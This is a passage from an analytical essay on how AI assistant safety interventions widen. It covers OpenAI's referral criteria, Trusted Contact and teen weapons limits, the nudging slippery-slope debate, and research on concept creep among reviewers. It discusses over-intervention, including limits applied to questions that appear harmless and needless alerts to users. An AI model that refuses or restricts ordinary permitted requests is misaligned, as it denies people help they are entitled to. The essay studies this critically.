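4. Did the operator announce the change, and say which dimension of scope was widening?
5. Can people undo it? This applies both to the person affected, who may want to leave, and to the operator, who may find that the change was a mistake.

Each answer should be considered separately, not added into a score. If the new scope serves a different purpose, as with the terrorism database, it is in effect a new measure. It may still be right, but the operator needs to justify it from the beginning. If evidence or counts are missing, the growth is not yet justified, though later figures might justify it. An operator should provide more evidence for an irreversible change, because its mistakes last.

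The table applies the questions to three of OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT.

| Question | Looser referral criteria | Trusted Contact | Weapons limits for predicted minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original purpose? | Yes, preventing serious violence | Yes, preventing suicide | Only if "teen safety" is read broadly |
| Evidence? | One missed case and expert advice | Expert guidance on social connection | A stated aim, without figures |
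| Needless interventions counted? | No, only a total for one quarter | No figures at launch | No figures |
| Announced? | Yes, but after the change | Yes, at launch | Yes, before the limits took effect |
| Can people undo it? | The criteria, but not a referral | Yes, except for an alert already sent | Adults can prove their age |

The looser referral criteria look like learning, because OpenAI kept its purpose and changed a rule that had failed. O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer the Tumbler Ridge account to the police. But a missed case shows only that the old criteria were too strict on that occasion, not how many harmless people the new criteria will bring to the attention of the police. The figure of more than 200 referrals doesn't help much because, as Rijo points out, OpenAI did not say how many led to arrests or charges, which countries they went to, or how many conversations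 they were drawn from.

OpenAI regularly publishes totals for its reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 for the first half of 2026. Similar totals for police referrals wouldn't reveal mistakes, but they would show how fast referrals are growing. The first Community Safety Report may not show whether referrals rose after OpenAI loosened its criteria. The report is due to cover July to December 2026, and the criteria had changed by February, so readers will be able to compare before and after only if the company adds older figures. The people affected also have little recourse. OpenAI's April post offers appeals against its enforcement decisions, such as bans, but describes no way to contest a referral, and the police would keep the information in any case.

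Trusted Contact is the best-justified case, mainly because users choose it. The evidence for it is weaker than the launch post makes it look. OpenAI relies on expert guidance about social connection and quotes the head of the American Psychological Association in support. That gives reason to expect that a call from a friend will help, but it doesn't show that alerts from a chatbot company lead to such calls, or that users won't become more guarded in what they type. Still, people who sign up have accepted the risk of a needless alert and picked who will get it, and they can leave at any time. The missing count therefore matters less here than with police referrals, though it would matter a great deal if OpenAI ever made the feature automatic.

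The weapons limits are harder to classify. OpenAI announced its age estimates in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) as a way to strengthen protections for teenagers, and wrote that it put teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom where these conflict. The restrictions reported at the time, for example in HealthDay's *OpenAI launches teen safe ChatGPT with parental controls* (2025), included a block on sexual content, which protects the teenager. Limits on weapons information are meant to prevent violence, so they also protect other people from the teenager. "Teen safety" can cover both, which makes it easy to overlook that the age estimate now serves a second purpose. This is about as close as the three changes come to function creep in Koops's sense.

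Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* that the limits apply even when a question "appears harmless". OpenAI has therefore accepted in advance that some interventions will be needless. A 15-year-old preparing for a hunting course may get a vaguer answer, and so may a 30-year-old whom the system takes for 15, until they prove their age to an outside company. This can be defended by comparison with shops, which need no evidence about a particular child to refuse to sell them a knife. An age limit is easier to apply than a judgement of character, and the child only has to wait. But a shop assistant can ask for a birth date, while the system has to guess age from how the user talks. The defence is weaker the more often the system guesses wrong, and Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI gave no figure for that.

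### Whether "creep" only means growth one dislikes

A sceptic could say that "creep" is just an insult. People who worry about surveillance will see creep in the referral criteria, while someone who lost a relative in Tumbler Ridge may see a correction that came far too late. Koops himself calls the term pejorative and asks why gradual expansion should be a concern at all. An essay from the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, answers Koops by arguing that function creep is the "modus operandi" of algorithmic systems and that people wrongly treat it as an exception. If nearly all such systems grow into new uses, "creep" may only mean growth that the speaker objects to.

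The test goes some way towards answering this, because most of its questions have the same answers whether or not one likes the measure. Supporters and opponents of police referrals will both fail to find a count of mistaken ones. The answers can also be unwelcome. Someone who hates the idea of a chatbot company writing to a user's friends has to admit that Trusted Contact does fairly well, and someone who wants teenagers kept away from weapons information has to admit that OpenAI has not shown the downsides of its limits. The questions also apply when an operator loosens a measure. When Altman promised adults looser rules in October 2025, the figure to ask for was the number of missed cases. If repurposing really is routine, operators should answer the questions at every extension.

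The question about purpose is the test's weak point, because holding an operator to its original words helps only if those words were specific. Almost any restriction on teenagers serves "teen safety", but very few serve a purpose as narrow as keeping sexual content from minors, so an operator that starts with a vague purpose gets an easier test. The test also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a change. But OpenAI published no count of mistakes under its older, stricter referral rule either, and a rule that is too narrow can lead to deaths. Even with complete figures, people would disagree about how many needless police visits are acceptable to prevent one attack.

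## The slippery slope argument about nudging and the replies to it

Judging each extension when it comes works only if people can still refuse the next one. Some critics of nudging doubt that they can, arguing that a mild measure makes stronger ones more likely and that people should weigh this risk before adopting the mild one. The debate was about government policies on pensions and cigarettes, but it produced a detailed account of how well-meant interventions grow.

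The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised nudging in their 2008 book *Nudge*. They call their position libertarian paternalism. It is paternalist because a planner tries to make people better off "as judged by themselves", and libertarian because people can easily refuse. In their examples, a cafeteria puts fruit ahead of cake, and an employer enrols staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. They regard this as a moderate position between leaving people alone and banning what is bad for them.

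### Rizzo and Whitman's argument

The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman predicted that the moderation would not last. They made the case in *Paternalist Slopes* (2007) and at greater length in *Little Brother Is Watching You* (2009). Their argument has five premises:

1. The people who decide on later measures are often not the people who adopted the first one, and may not respect its limits.
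2. The case for nudging relies on vague concepts and places soft and hard measures on one continuum, so there is no obvious place to stop.
3. Once a mild measure is in force, several processes make a stronger one more likely, and interest groups push mostly towards more intervention.
4. Policymakers have the same biases as the people they want to help, and so underrate this risk.
5. A higher chance of bad measures later is a cost of the first measure.

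Whitman and Rizzo conclude that a nudge makes a ban more likely but not inevitable, and they accept that the risk can be worth taking if the nudge's benefits are large enough.

People often answer slippery slope arguments by saying that we can do the right thing now and refuse to do the wrong thing later. Whitman and Rizzo reply that different people may be making the decision later. They borrow the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between a reasonable line, which people can defend with good arguments, and an effective line, which they actually respect. Setting adulthood at 18 is arbitrary but effective, while a careful distinction in a law journal may be reasonable and still have no effect on a legislature.

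Rizzo and Whitman take the idea of a continuum from Sunstein and Thaler, who wrote that what matters is the cost of choosing otherwise and described this as "a continuum rather than a sharp dichotomy". Sunstein and Thaler's examples run from the cafeteria to pension enrolment, then to employment rights that a worker can waive only after consulting a lawyer and waiting three weeks. At the far end are motorcycle helmet laws, which a rider can defy by risking the fine. Rizzo and Whitman object that the continuum ignores who imposes the cost. They see a café owner's choice about desserts as different in kind from a law, because only the law coerces anyone.

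### Why "true preferences" are hard to pin down

A nudge is supposed to serve what people really want, but people want different things at different times. Suppose a woman values $100 in two years as much as $90 in one year, but values $100 in one year only as much as $80 now. She would choose $100 in two years over $85 in one. A year later, she would rather take the $85 immediately, because the $100 is still a year away and is now worth only $80 to her.

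Economists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting. The contradiction alone does not show that the impatient choice is the mistake, though some of them treat it as one. She would be consistent if she were always patient or always impatient. She may even understand the burden of waiting better when the moment arrives. Real people also have more than two levels of patience. Thaler himself found in 1981 that people discounted money at 345% a year over one month, 120% over one year and 19% over ten years.

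An official setting a tax on fatty food or a default savings rate has to choose a point on that scale, and the theory does not supply one. The next official can choose a slightly more patient point for equally good reasons. Sunstein and Thaler concede the underlying problem when they write that if the arrangement of options changes what people choose, their true preferences "do not formally exist".

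Vague terms make slippery slopes more likely because they lead people to decide new cases by their resemblance to old ones, and a chain of small resemblances can connect very different things. In some psychology experiments, people also widened a category as clear cases of it became rare. The philosopher Helena Siipi similarly argues in *Danger of Slippery Slopes in Nudge Research* that broad definitions of "nudge" help researchers slide from acceptable nudges to manipulative ones.

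### Five mechanisms

The economists Whitman and Rizzo took much of their account of how slippery slopes work from the legal scholar Eugene Volokh. His *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) distinguished several processes by which one decision can lead to another that is logically separate from it. Whitman and Rizzo applied five processes to paternalism.

A measure can alter economic incentives and so change behaviour in a way that makes another measure look necessary. For example, a government might tax fatty food to help people who give in to temptation. Some of them will keep eating it and put the higher bill on a credit card. They then save too little, which gives officials a reason to intervene in saving as well.

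*Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2022) reprints Volokh's example of a country deciding whether to ban marijuana. Some voters would prefer to keep it legal, but once a ban exists they want the police to enforce it rigorously, perhaps because they dislike seeing people ignore the law. Together with the supporters of a harsh ban, they can form a majority for searches and penalties that most voters did not support at the start.

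**Deference to perceived authority.** Most voters cannot check behavioural research, so they trust the experts. Thaler and Sunstein once cited a figure that 61% of Americans were overweight or obese, and wrote that it was hard to claim Americans ate optimal diets. In another paper they added that rational people also care about taste. A legislator who remembers only the first statement may believe science has shown that health is the right goal for everyone, and so vote for a food ban.

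**Bias toward simple principles.** Supporters of motorcycle helmet laws argue both that helmets protect riders and that they save public emergency rooms money. Years later, someone may cite the law as proof that the state can restrict people for their own good, and apply that principle to an activity that costs nobody else anything.

Experts simplify too. The economist Colin Camerer and colleagues proposed that a policy is justified if *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* > 0, where *p* is the share of people who behave irrationally, *B* is the benefit to each of them and *C* is the cost to each of the others. If one person in ten is irrational, *B* has to be more than nine times *C*. Yet Camerer and colleagues also wrote that as long as *p* is above zero, one can conclude "with some confidence" that the policy does more good than harm. They corrected this in their next paragraph, but a busy official might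 miss the correction.

Slippery slopes can arise through reframing of the status quo, in which adopting one policy makes a stricter one look like the middle option. People tend to choose the middle option. In one experiment, half the participants chose a cheap camera over a mid-priced one, but many more chose the mid-priced camera when the experimenters added an expensive one. Smoking bans on aeroplanes and in workplaces were once the middle position. After legislators adopted them, bans in restaurants and bars became the middle position, and some Californian towns went on to ban smoking on beaches and pavements.

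A continuum could also lead towards less paternalism, but Rizzo and Whitman expect it to lead towards more, because organised interests usually gain from that. Their example is the official threshold for being overweight. In the late 1990s, American health authorities lowered it to a body mass index of 25, which added almost 40 million Americans to the category. The change followed a World Health Organization report drafted largely under a task force funded mainly by two makers of weight-loss drugs.

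### Why biased policymakers matter

Rizzo and Whitman think that slippery slopes can occur even if every official is rational, but they add that officials probably aren't. They argue that advocates of nudging, who say ordinary people are short-sighted and easily swayed by framing, should expect the same of officials. A short-sighted politician will take the credit for a small food tax now and give too little weight to the chance that a successor will raise it. People who misjudge their own diet also bear most of the consequences, while a politician's mistake falls on everyone else.

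They call this the most tentative part of their case because nobody had tested these biases in slippery slope situations and some might cancel each other out.

### The exchange between Whitman and Thaler

In 2010 the libertarian Cato Institute hosted a debate in its online journal, Cato Unbound. Whitman's lead essay, *The Rise of the New Paternalism*, described how pension rules might tighten in steps. A law requiring employers to enrol their staff, with a right to opt out, seems moderate at first. Once that is normal, a plan that raises contributions over time becomes the moderate proposal. Next comes enrolment with a choice of investments but no right to opt out, and finally compulsory saving at a set minimum in a few approved funds.

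A study cited by Whitman and Rizzo gave some reason to expect pressure for a second step. James Choi and colleagues found that automatic enrolment brought more workers into pension plans, but that people stayed at the low default contribution and in the cautious default fund. In their sample, the two effects on saving roughly cancelled out, so an official who wanted people to save more would have concluded that the nudge had not worked.

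In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein had answered that we should adopt good first proposals and "do whatever it takes to pour sand on the slope". Whitman thought this repeated the error that nudgers want to correct in other people, which is accepting a benefit today while playing down the harm that comes later.

Replying in Cato Unbound, Thaler joked that Whitman suffered from "bathmophobia", a fear of slopes, and asked for evidence. If nudges create a slope, he wrote, outright bans should create a cliff, yet Americans repealed Prohibition and it did not lead to a series of similar laws. He granted that smoking laws had become steadily stricter, but said they mostly protect bystanders and had not led to crackdowns elsewhere. He also argued that some paternalism is unavoidable. When professors at his university forgot to choose their benefits for the coming year, the university had to either repeat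 last year's choice or give them nothing. He added that people can use a slope argument against anything, as opponents of a volunteer army once did.

Whitman's reply, *My Fears Affirmed* (Cato Unbound), listed six points that Thaler had not addressed, including short-sighted officials, interest groups and people's tolerance of small changes. Prohibition, he wrote, was already the bottom of a slope, and the drug laws had led to police raids without warning and the seizure of property without proof of guilt. He argued that the need for some default did not make sin taxes or compulsory cooling-off periods unavoidable, and that nudgers cannot promise to serve people's true preferences while saying that such preferences may not exist. His later *Intentions versus Consequences* (Cato Unbound, 2010) added that planners who don't know what people want fall back on their own preferences, however good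 their intentions.

The legal scholar Jonathan Klick, also writing in Cato Unbound, drew the opposite conclusion from Thaler's example. The American temperance movement began with voluntary pledges not to drink spirits. When too few people pledged, campaigners lobbied for local bans, then state bans and finally national Prohibition. Klick had no strong objection to nudges that private firms adopt by choice. He worried that in government, officials and lobbyists would do the nudging instead of Thaler, and that people would lose the ability to decide well if others kept protecting them.

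Thaler's demand for evidence was fair, and his critics only partly met it. Smoking and drug laws grew out of earlier restrictions, not nudges. Temperance comes closer, but hostility to drink may have led to both the pledge and the ban, in which case the pledge did not cause the ban. But Thaler hardly engaged with the mechanisms. His reply that he and Sunstein would stop at nudges doesn't address the argument, which is about what other people will do with their ideas.

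### Whether nudges have led to mandates

Three years later, the economist Bryan Caplan offered an explanation for the lack of nudges that became mandates in a post on Econlib (2013). He quoted his colleague Don Boudreaux, who pointed out that governments usually issue commands from the start. The United States never nudged people to avoid marijuana or to pay into Social Security before it ordered them to. With so few nudges to observe, the missing cases are weak evidence against a slippery slope. Boudreaux expected officials who did try a nudge to turn it into a command if it failed.

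But his point also weakens the slope argument. A government willing to issue commands does not need to start with nudges, and a nudge may sometimes replace a ban.

There is better evidence that experts call for stronger measures when a nudge disappoints. Bet On It's *Escaping Paternalism Book Club*, Caplan's review of a later book by Rizzo and Whitman, quotes their example of a 2010 newspaper opinion piece by the behavioural economist George Loewenstein and the physician Peter Ubel. Calorie counts on restaurant menus had barely changed what people ate, so they proposed making unhealthy food relatively more expensive. This is an example of the enforcement mechanism, but it shows only that experts proposed a stronger policy, not that a government adopted one.

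The meaning of "nudge" has also widened. When New York's mayor wanted to cap the size of soda cups in 2012, the economist Justin Wolfers called the cap a nudge, because customers could buy two smaller cups. The blog Offsetting Behaviour (2012) replied that by the same logic a law against employing a nanny for more than three days a week would be a nudge, since parents could hire a second nanny.

Sunstein's later *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* does not directly answer the slope argument. He still prefers nudges, but where the evidence is very strong he accepts some mandates and bans that protect people from their own mistakes, such as seat belt laws. He also describes "coercive paternalists", among them the philosopher Sarah Conly, who start from the same research on human error and think that nudgers lack the courage to draw the logical conclusion. Their views support Rizzo and Whitman's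 warning that the framework could justify much more than its founders wanted. But they argue openly for bans on their merits, whereas the mechanisms involve a gradual, unnoticed slide.

Volokh was cautious about his own theory, calling the slope that depends on people ignoring small changes "a plausible phenomenon, but far from a certain one" in The Volokh Conspiracy. The evidence on nudging justifies about the same level of confidence.

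### What carries over to a private assistant

Rizzo and Whitman would probably see little wrong with an assistant that suggests a break, since they stress the difference between private and public measures. Unlike someone subject to a criminal law, a user who dislikes ChatGPT's warnings can switch to another assistant. Any version of the slippery slope argument that applies to assistants therefore has to hold even though users can leave.

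**Later decision-makers.** An operator can tighten a rule without a vote, and its next managers need not respect a limit that today's managers took seriously. But it can loosen the rule just as easily. Prohibition lasted 14 years, while Sam Altman promised adults looser rules within two months of OpenAI's post about expanding its interventions. Rizzo and Whitman thought movement back towards less paternalism unlikely, so this ease of reversal is a real difference between an operator's rules and laws.

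**Vague concepts and a continuum.** This premise carries over easily to assistants, because their interventions also differ by small steps and terms such as OpenAI's "warning signs" are vague. The trouble with true preferences returns as well. A user might say in the afternoon that she wants to stop chatting at eleven, then at eleven want to go on. An assistant that insists on the break is favoring her earlier preference over her current one.

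An AI assistant can at least ask its user which of her wishes should count, which a legislator cannot do with millions of people. *AI-enhanced nudging in public policy* likewise discusses how personalisation could help nudges better respect people's own ends. However, the economist David Friedman observes in *Rationality, Nudges and Slippery Slopes* that someone who does not want people to opt out will be tempted to make opting out harder bit by bit, or to stop mentioning that they can.

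The slippery slope mechanism that best fits operators is the one Volokh calls cost-lowering. His example, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June*, is a gun register, which could make it easier to confiscate guns later. Rizzo and Whitman note that collecting a tax of $1.25 costs hardly more than collecting one of $1.00, while introducing the $1.00 tax requires a whole new system. OpenAI already had linked accounts and a review process for its parental alerts when it extended them beyond acute distress. It might have extended them anyway, but the existing system made this cheaper.

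Enforcement needs also have a close parallel in AI assistance. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the second account showed that a ban is easy to evade, which created a need for more observation. The formula from Camerer and colleagues also applies to warnings. If one user in a thousand is in danger, a warning shown to everybody has to help that user more than 999 times as much as it burdens each of the others. The simple principle that "some users are in danger" replaces this calculation.

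The evidence on altered incentives is more speculative. In experiments by the psychologists Ayelet Fishbach and Yaacov Trope, which Rizzo and Whitman cite, students made less effort at self-control when somebody else supplied the pressure. Users might similarly stop keeping track of time once an assistant does it for them, and the operator might then see long sessions as a reason for firmer reminders, but nobody in this debate has tested that on assistants.

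**Biased decision-makers.** An operator's staff are as prone to bias as government officials, but the company loses customers over some of its mistakes. Most politicians lack this incentive to avoid needless interventions. It is strongest for caveats and break reminders, which irritate many paying users, and weak for a mistaken police report, which does severe harm but only to one user.

Being able to opt out protects users only if they notice what they would be opting out of. The legal scholar Karen Yeung uses "hypernudge" for steering that relies on large amounts of personal data. She calls it "nimble, unobtrusive and highly potent" because it gives each person a personalised set of choices (quoted in Hofmann, 2026, *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*). Everyone could see when a smoking ban reached the beach, but if each user gets a different threshold that keeps changing,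 users have no common starting point from which to notice the drift. Thaler and Sunstein's publicity test, which requires planners to be willing to defend their methods openly, therefore matters more here than in a cafeteria.

Hofmann, a medical ethicist, argues that AI systems can be paternalistic in soft and hard ways, for example by blocking access to certain choices. He finds it unusual that there seems to be no "pater", or father, whom anyone could ask for reasons, and that users cannot easily tell whether a restriction serves them or the provider. His description fits a habit acquired in training fairly well, but it fits referral criteria less well because identifiable people at a company wrote them and could explain them.

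Nudges can raise new concerns as they reach more people, even if they don't get stronger. A single setting in ChatGPT can reach hundreds of millions of people, more than live under most governments. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) warns that nudging on this scale could turn soft paternalism into "a kind of soft totalitarianism" by shaping how whole populations think. The phrase is dramatic and the outcome is a prediction, but mild steering of very many people would be enough to produce it, even if nudges never became bans.

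Sunstein, who is more hopeful, proposes "Choice Engines" in the abstract of *Liberal AI* (2026). These are AI systems that help people overcome biases and a lack of information while leaving the decision to them. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* objects that even these systems would steer people towards choices they would not have made on their own. Sunstein also imagines that the law might require such systems. If it did, users who left one assistant would only find another under the same rule, so the distinction between private and public measures, on which Rizzo and Whitman relied, would no longer protect them.

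## How the category of harm widens as it is applied

An operator can leave a written rule unchanged and still intervene more often, because people decide which cases fall under it. Someone who reviews flagged chats all day may widen a category such as "credible threat" without choosing to. Psychologists have described two processes that could cause this. In prevalence-induced concept change, clear cases of a category become rarer and a person starts, within minutes, to count milder ones. Concept creep happens across a culture over decades, as words such as "trauma" and "abuse" come to cover more.

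### Blue dots, threatening faces and research proposals

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time for half a second each, and asked whether each dot was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue, and at first half of them came from the blue end of the range. That share stayed the same for one group of students. For the other group, it began to fall after 200 dots and was only 6% from the 351st dot onwards.

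The group with the steady mix judged the last 200 dots the same way as the first 200. The other group began to call some dots blue that it had earlier called not blue. These were mostly from the middle of the range, where a dot could be seen as either colour.

The same shift appeared when the researchers told students in advance that blue dots would become less common. In another version, with 91 students, the researchers asked some to do their best to give the same answer if they saw a dot again. They gave others the same instruction and also offered $10 to each of the five most consistent participants. Both groups still shifted.

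Levari and colleagues report the size of the shift as curves and regression coefficients, not as a percentage of dots, so the coefficients are useful mainly for comparing groups. Compared with the steady group, the coefficient was about 22 for students with no special instruction, 28 for those who were only asked to be consistent, and 15 for those who could also win money. The shift was therefore about 30% smaller with the prize than with no special instruction, while asking for consistency alone did not reduce it.

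The shift also appeared when the researchers cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 6% in one step. When they raised it from 6% to 50%, the category narrowed, and students rejected some dots they had earlier called blue.

Two further experiments used social judgements. In one, 48 students decided whether computer-generated faces were threatening. As threatening faces became rare, the students began to judge milder ones as threatening. In the other, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. Some proposals were plainly unethical, such as one in which participants would lick frozen human faeces. Others were ambiguous, such as one in which a researcher would hand out a plant as a remedy for itching when it actually causes it. As the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous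 ones.

The ethics board experiment most resembles reviewing chats, of the experiments here, because the students read short texts and decided what to forbid. But they were playing a role for about an hour, and nobody suffered if they were wrong.

### When the shift disappears or reverses

Older research had found the opposite, that people usually miss more of what they are searching for when it is rare. In a simulated baggage check, volunteers missed a much larger share of the guns and knives after the proportion of bags containing one fell from 50% to 2%. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced much of the difference between the two results to whether people learn if their answers were right.

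In one experiment, 51 people judged dots both with and without feedback after each answer. When blue dots became rare, people without feedback called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as in the 2018 experiments. With feedback, the same people called fewer of them blue. In a pilot version, the category of blue widened by 0.6 standard deviations without feedback and narrowed by 1.2 with it.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback keep a rough count of their own answers. If they notice they are saying "blue" less and less, they may suspect they have become too strict and compensate. People with feedback instead notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms. This explanation is slightly hard to reconcile with the students who knew that blue dots would become rarer and still shifted their judgments, though people often make poor use of such information.

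Range-frequency theory is a rival account in which people judge an item by its position among the items they have seen recently. A purplish dot looks bluer after a long run of purple ones. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, by Albrecht and Spektor, cites later work by Levari in support. The shift in judgments shrank or vanished when the experimenter also widened the range of the rare category, so that ambiguous items kept their relative position.

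*The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a conference abstract, reports two more experiments that reproduced the colour result. The evidence on trained people and social categories is weaker. In a study that Lyu and colleagues cite, fingerprint examiners who got no feedback did not shift their standard in either direction. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* reports that, without feedback, neither experts nor novices changed their standard when looking for blast cells, which are immature blood cells.

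In 2024, Clearer Thinking also failed to replicate the finding that young women who saw more and more thin bodies became readier to call other bodies overweight. Its replication had 201 participants, compared with 419 in the original study, and found an effect in the same direction, but the effect was much smaller and could easily have been chance. Clearer Thinking considers this weak evidence against the effect because participants, as in the original design, rarely saw the ambiguous bodies on which people were most likely to change their minds. Albrecht and Spektor note that the shift seems to occur for women's bodies but not for men's. Simple comparison with recent examples would not predict that difference.

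### Concept creep

The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the idea of concept creep. In *Concept Creep* (2016), he argued that psychology's concepts of harm had spread horizontally, to new kinds of cases, and vertically, to milder ones.

Haslam, Tse and De Deyne (2021), in *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization*, use bullying as an example of a widening concept. In the 1970s, researchers used the word for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone weaker. The concept then spread horizontally, to new kinds of cases, such as behavior in offices or online and the shunning of a colleague. It also spread vertically, to less severe cases, including acts that were unintentional, happened once or targeted someone of equal power. "Abuse" similarly came to include emotional abuse and neglect. In an assistant's rules, horizontal creep would add subjects. Vertical creep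 would count milder remarks as signs of harm, which would in effect lower the threshold.

Researchers have tested the idea by measuring how words are used in large collections of text. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (Baes, Haslam and Vylomova, 2024) measures a word's breadth by comparing sentences that contain it. The less alike the sentences are, the broader the word. To measure severity, researchers look at the five words on either side of the word and check how emotional those words seem to people.

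There is fairly good evidence for horizontal spread. In about 800,000 abstracts of psychology articles from 1970 to 2018, for instance, "addiction" became less associated with drugs and more with behaviour such as gaming. The evidence for vertical spread is mixed. Researchers found that "trauma" had come to appear alongside milder words in psychology abstracts, but that "anxiety" and "depression" had come to appear alongside more severe ones.

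In *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression*, Pisl, Bucur and Podina (2025) examined the opening paragraphs of 4.7 million *New York Times* articles. They found that the word "depression" had taken on a more severe meaning since 1970, while the severity of "trauma" and "anxiety" had not clearly changed. Most of the rise for "depression" disappeared once they accounted for how often the word appeared in discussions of mental health rather than, say, the economy. All eight everyday words they tested, including "sad" and "worried", had also moved closer to the language of mental health. Designers of AI assistants might worry most about this last result, because a user who types "I'm sad" may now sound more like a patient than they would have in 1980.

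Official definitions of mental disorders have been more stable than critics expected. Haslam and colleagues describe an analysis of studies that diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the American diagnostic manual. It found that the criteria did not loosen overall between 1980 and 2013, although some diagnoses, such as autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, did widen. Written criteria can therefore stay fairly stable while ordinary usage changes.

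Haslam sees benefits as well as harms in the spread. Calling neglect "abuse" helps people to see it as a problem, and in one study people with a broader concept of mental disorder were more willing to seek help. But in an experiment that Haslam and colleagues cite, researchers led some people to adopt a broader concept of trauma, and those people were more likely to suffer lasting effects from a disturbing video. Some of the widening is deliberate. *A new paradigm for defining trauma*, for example, argues that more kinds of event can traumatise people.

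The philosopher Eve Kitsik (2025) argues in *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention* that widening a concept changes which problems a community spends its time and money on, and that critics are wrong to worry about misunderstanding instead. Broad words seldom stop people from understanding one another, she says, because a speaker can always add "slightly" or "at work". She adds that the political right also widens concepts, such as "censorship" and "cancelling". But her reassurance about communication depends on those qualifiers. A reviewer who can only mark a chat "harmful" or "not harmful" cannot add "slightly", so a tired student's grim joke may get the same label as a plan for suicide.

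Haslam has suggested that falling violence may have helped concepts of harm to spread. This resembles the result of the blue-dot experiment, but the resemblance is not evidence that the same process is at work. Levari and colleagues could rule out other causes because they controlled what each student saw. In society, campaigns, new laws and new technology all changed along with the rate of violence. People can also change language by arguing for a wider definition, which nobody did in the experiment.

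### Labellers and reviewers

Two groups of people apply an operator's rules about harm. Labellers mark example conversations that developers use to train and test classifiers, and reviewers read flagged chats and decide what happens to the user. Either group could drift, gradually applying an unchanged rule to milder cases. There seem to be no published tests of this on moderators or labellers, so what follows is an inference from the experiments.

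Reviewers resemble the people without feedback in that they judge one case after another and often never learn whether a user was really in danger. The mix of cases they see also depends on the classifier that fills their queue. If an operator lowers the score at which the classifier flags a chat, as it might after a missed case, more mild chats enter the queue and the share of severe ones falls. The reviewers may then begin to treat milder chats as severe. The operator may well announce the change to the classifier, but nobody would announce or even notice the resulting change in the reviewers' judgement.

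OpenAI's staff may drift less than the students in the laboratory did, because they use structured criteria for the most serious cases and read the surrounding conversation, while the students saw each dot for half a second. The fingerprint examiners' results also suggest that expertise may protect people from drift to some extent.

A quota would make the problem worse. Suppose a team reviews 1,000 flagged chats a day, and its manager expects about 100 "harmful" labels as a sign that everyone is working properly. Over a year, the team bans most of the dangerous accounts.

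| Daily figures | At the start | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Severe chats | 100 | 20 |
| Mild chats | 200 | 200 |
| Harmless chats | 700 | 780 |
| Chats labelled harmful | 100 | 100 |
| Mild chats among those labelled harmful | 0 | 80 |

Severe cases have fallen by 80%, but the number of chats labeled harmful is the same, so the manager may think the team has achieved nothing and ask for stronger measures. Each day, 80 people receive a response meant for severe cases. If the company trains its next classifier on these labels, the classifier will flag more chats like theirs.

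The quota is enough to produce these figures, even if every reviewer can still tell which chats are mild. Prevalence-induced concept change could produce similar figures without a quota, because the mild chats would look worse to reviewers than they did a year earlier. Dropping the quota would remove its effect on the figures, but it would not correct such a shift in judgment.

Counting milder cases is sometimes right. Levari and colleagues observe that a shopper should accept speckled bananas when yellow ones are scarce, but that a police officer should not start treating jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. If the team's label leads to an offer of a call with a counsellor, and 100 calls are available each day, it makes sense to offer them to the 100 users who seem worst off. If the label leads to a ban, the standard should stay the same unless the operator decides to change it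 and can explain why.

Changes in staff could also look like drift. Haslam and colleagues report that people who define bullying broadly also tend to define trauma and prejudice broadly, so replacing half a team might change its labels even if no individual's definitions had changed. Concept creep could have the same effect over a longer period, as younger recruits apply newer meanings of "abuse" to guidelines that an older colleague wrote.

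A language model used as the judge would not obviously have the same problem, because a model that receives each chat in a fresh prompt has no earlier chats to compare it with. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on sequences in which one category became rare, and it leaned towards the common category, missing 39% of the rare cases in one test. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that most of the language models that judged the safety of text kept the same verdict on a large majority of samples even after receiving new context. Neither result rules out drift in a large model, but they suggest its mistakes may come from rigidity instead. A rigid judge would also preserve whatever standard its human labellers had when the developer trained it.

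Operators could check human reviewers for drift fairly easily. Lyu and colleagues suggest mixing cases with known answers into radiologists' work and giving immediate feedback on them. A review team could do the same with old chats whose labels it agreed on at the outset. If reviewers called a chat mild in January and call it harmful in June, either their standard or the rule has changed. But researchers did not know how well occasional feedback works, and an agreed label shows only what the team once thought, not whether the user was in danger.

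The balance of feedback also matters. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* describes a mammography task in which Kunar and colleagues gave participants exaggerated feedback about the cancers they had missed. Cancers were rare, which normally makes people miss more of them, but these participants became too ready to report one. Reviewers get similar feedback when they hear about every missed case through the news or a lawsuit but seldom hear about needless interventions.

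## Why missed cases push thresholds down

The managers who set an operator's thresholds get the same lopsided feedback as its reviewers, so even a manager with perfectly steady judgement could set a threshold too low. A short calculation shows by how much.

### When an intervention is worth it

Suppose an operator thinks there is a probability *p* that a user is in danger or dangerous. If it intervenes and nothing was wrong, the cost is C_needless. If it does nothing and the danger was real, the cost is C_missed. The expected cost of intervening is (1 − *p*) × C_needless, and the expected cost of doing nothing is *p* × C_missed. The operator should intervene when doing nothing has the higher expected cost, which is when *p* is greater than

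*t* = C_needless / (C_needless + C_missed)

This is the formula from Camerer and colleagues, rearranged to give a threshold. Medicine has a similar rule. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived the probabilities of disease at which a doctor should test a patient or begin treatment.

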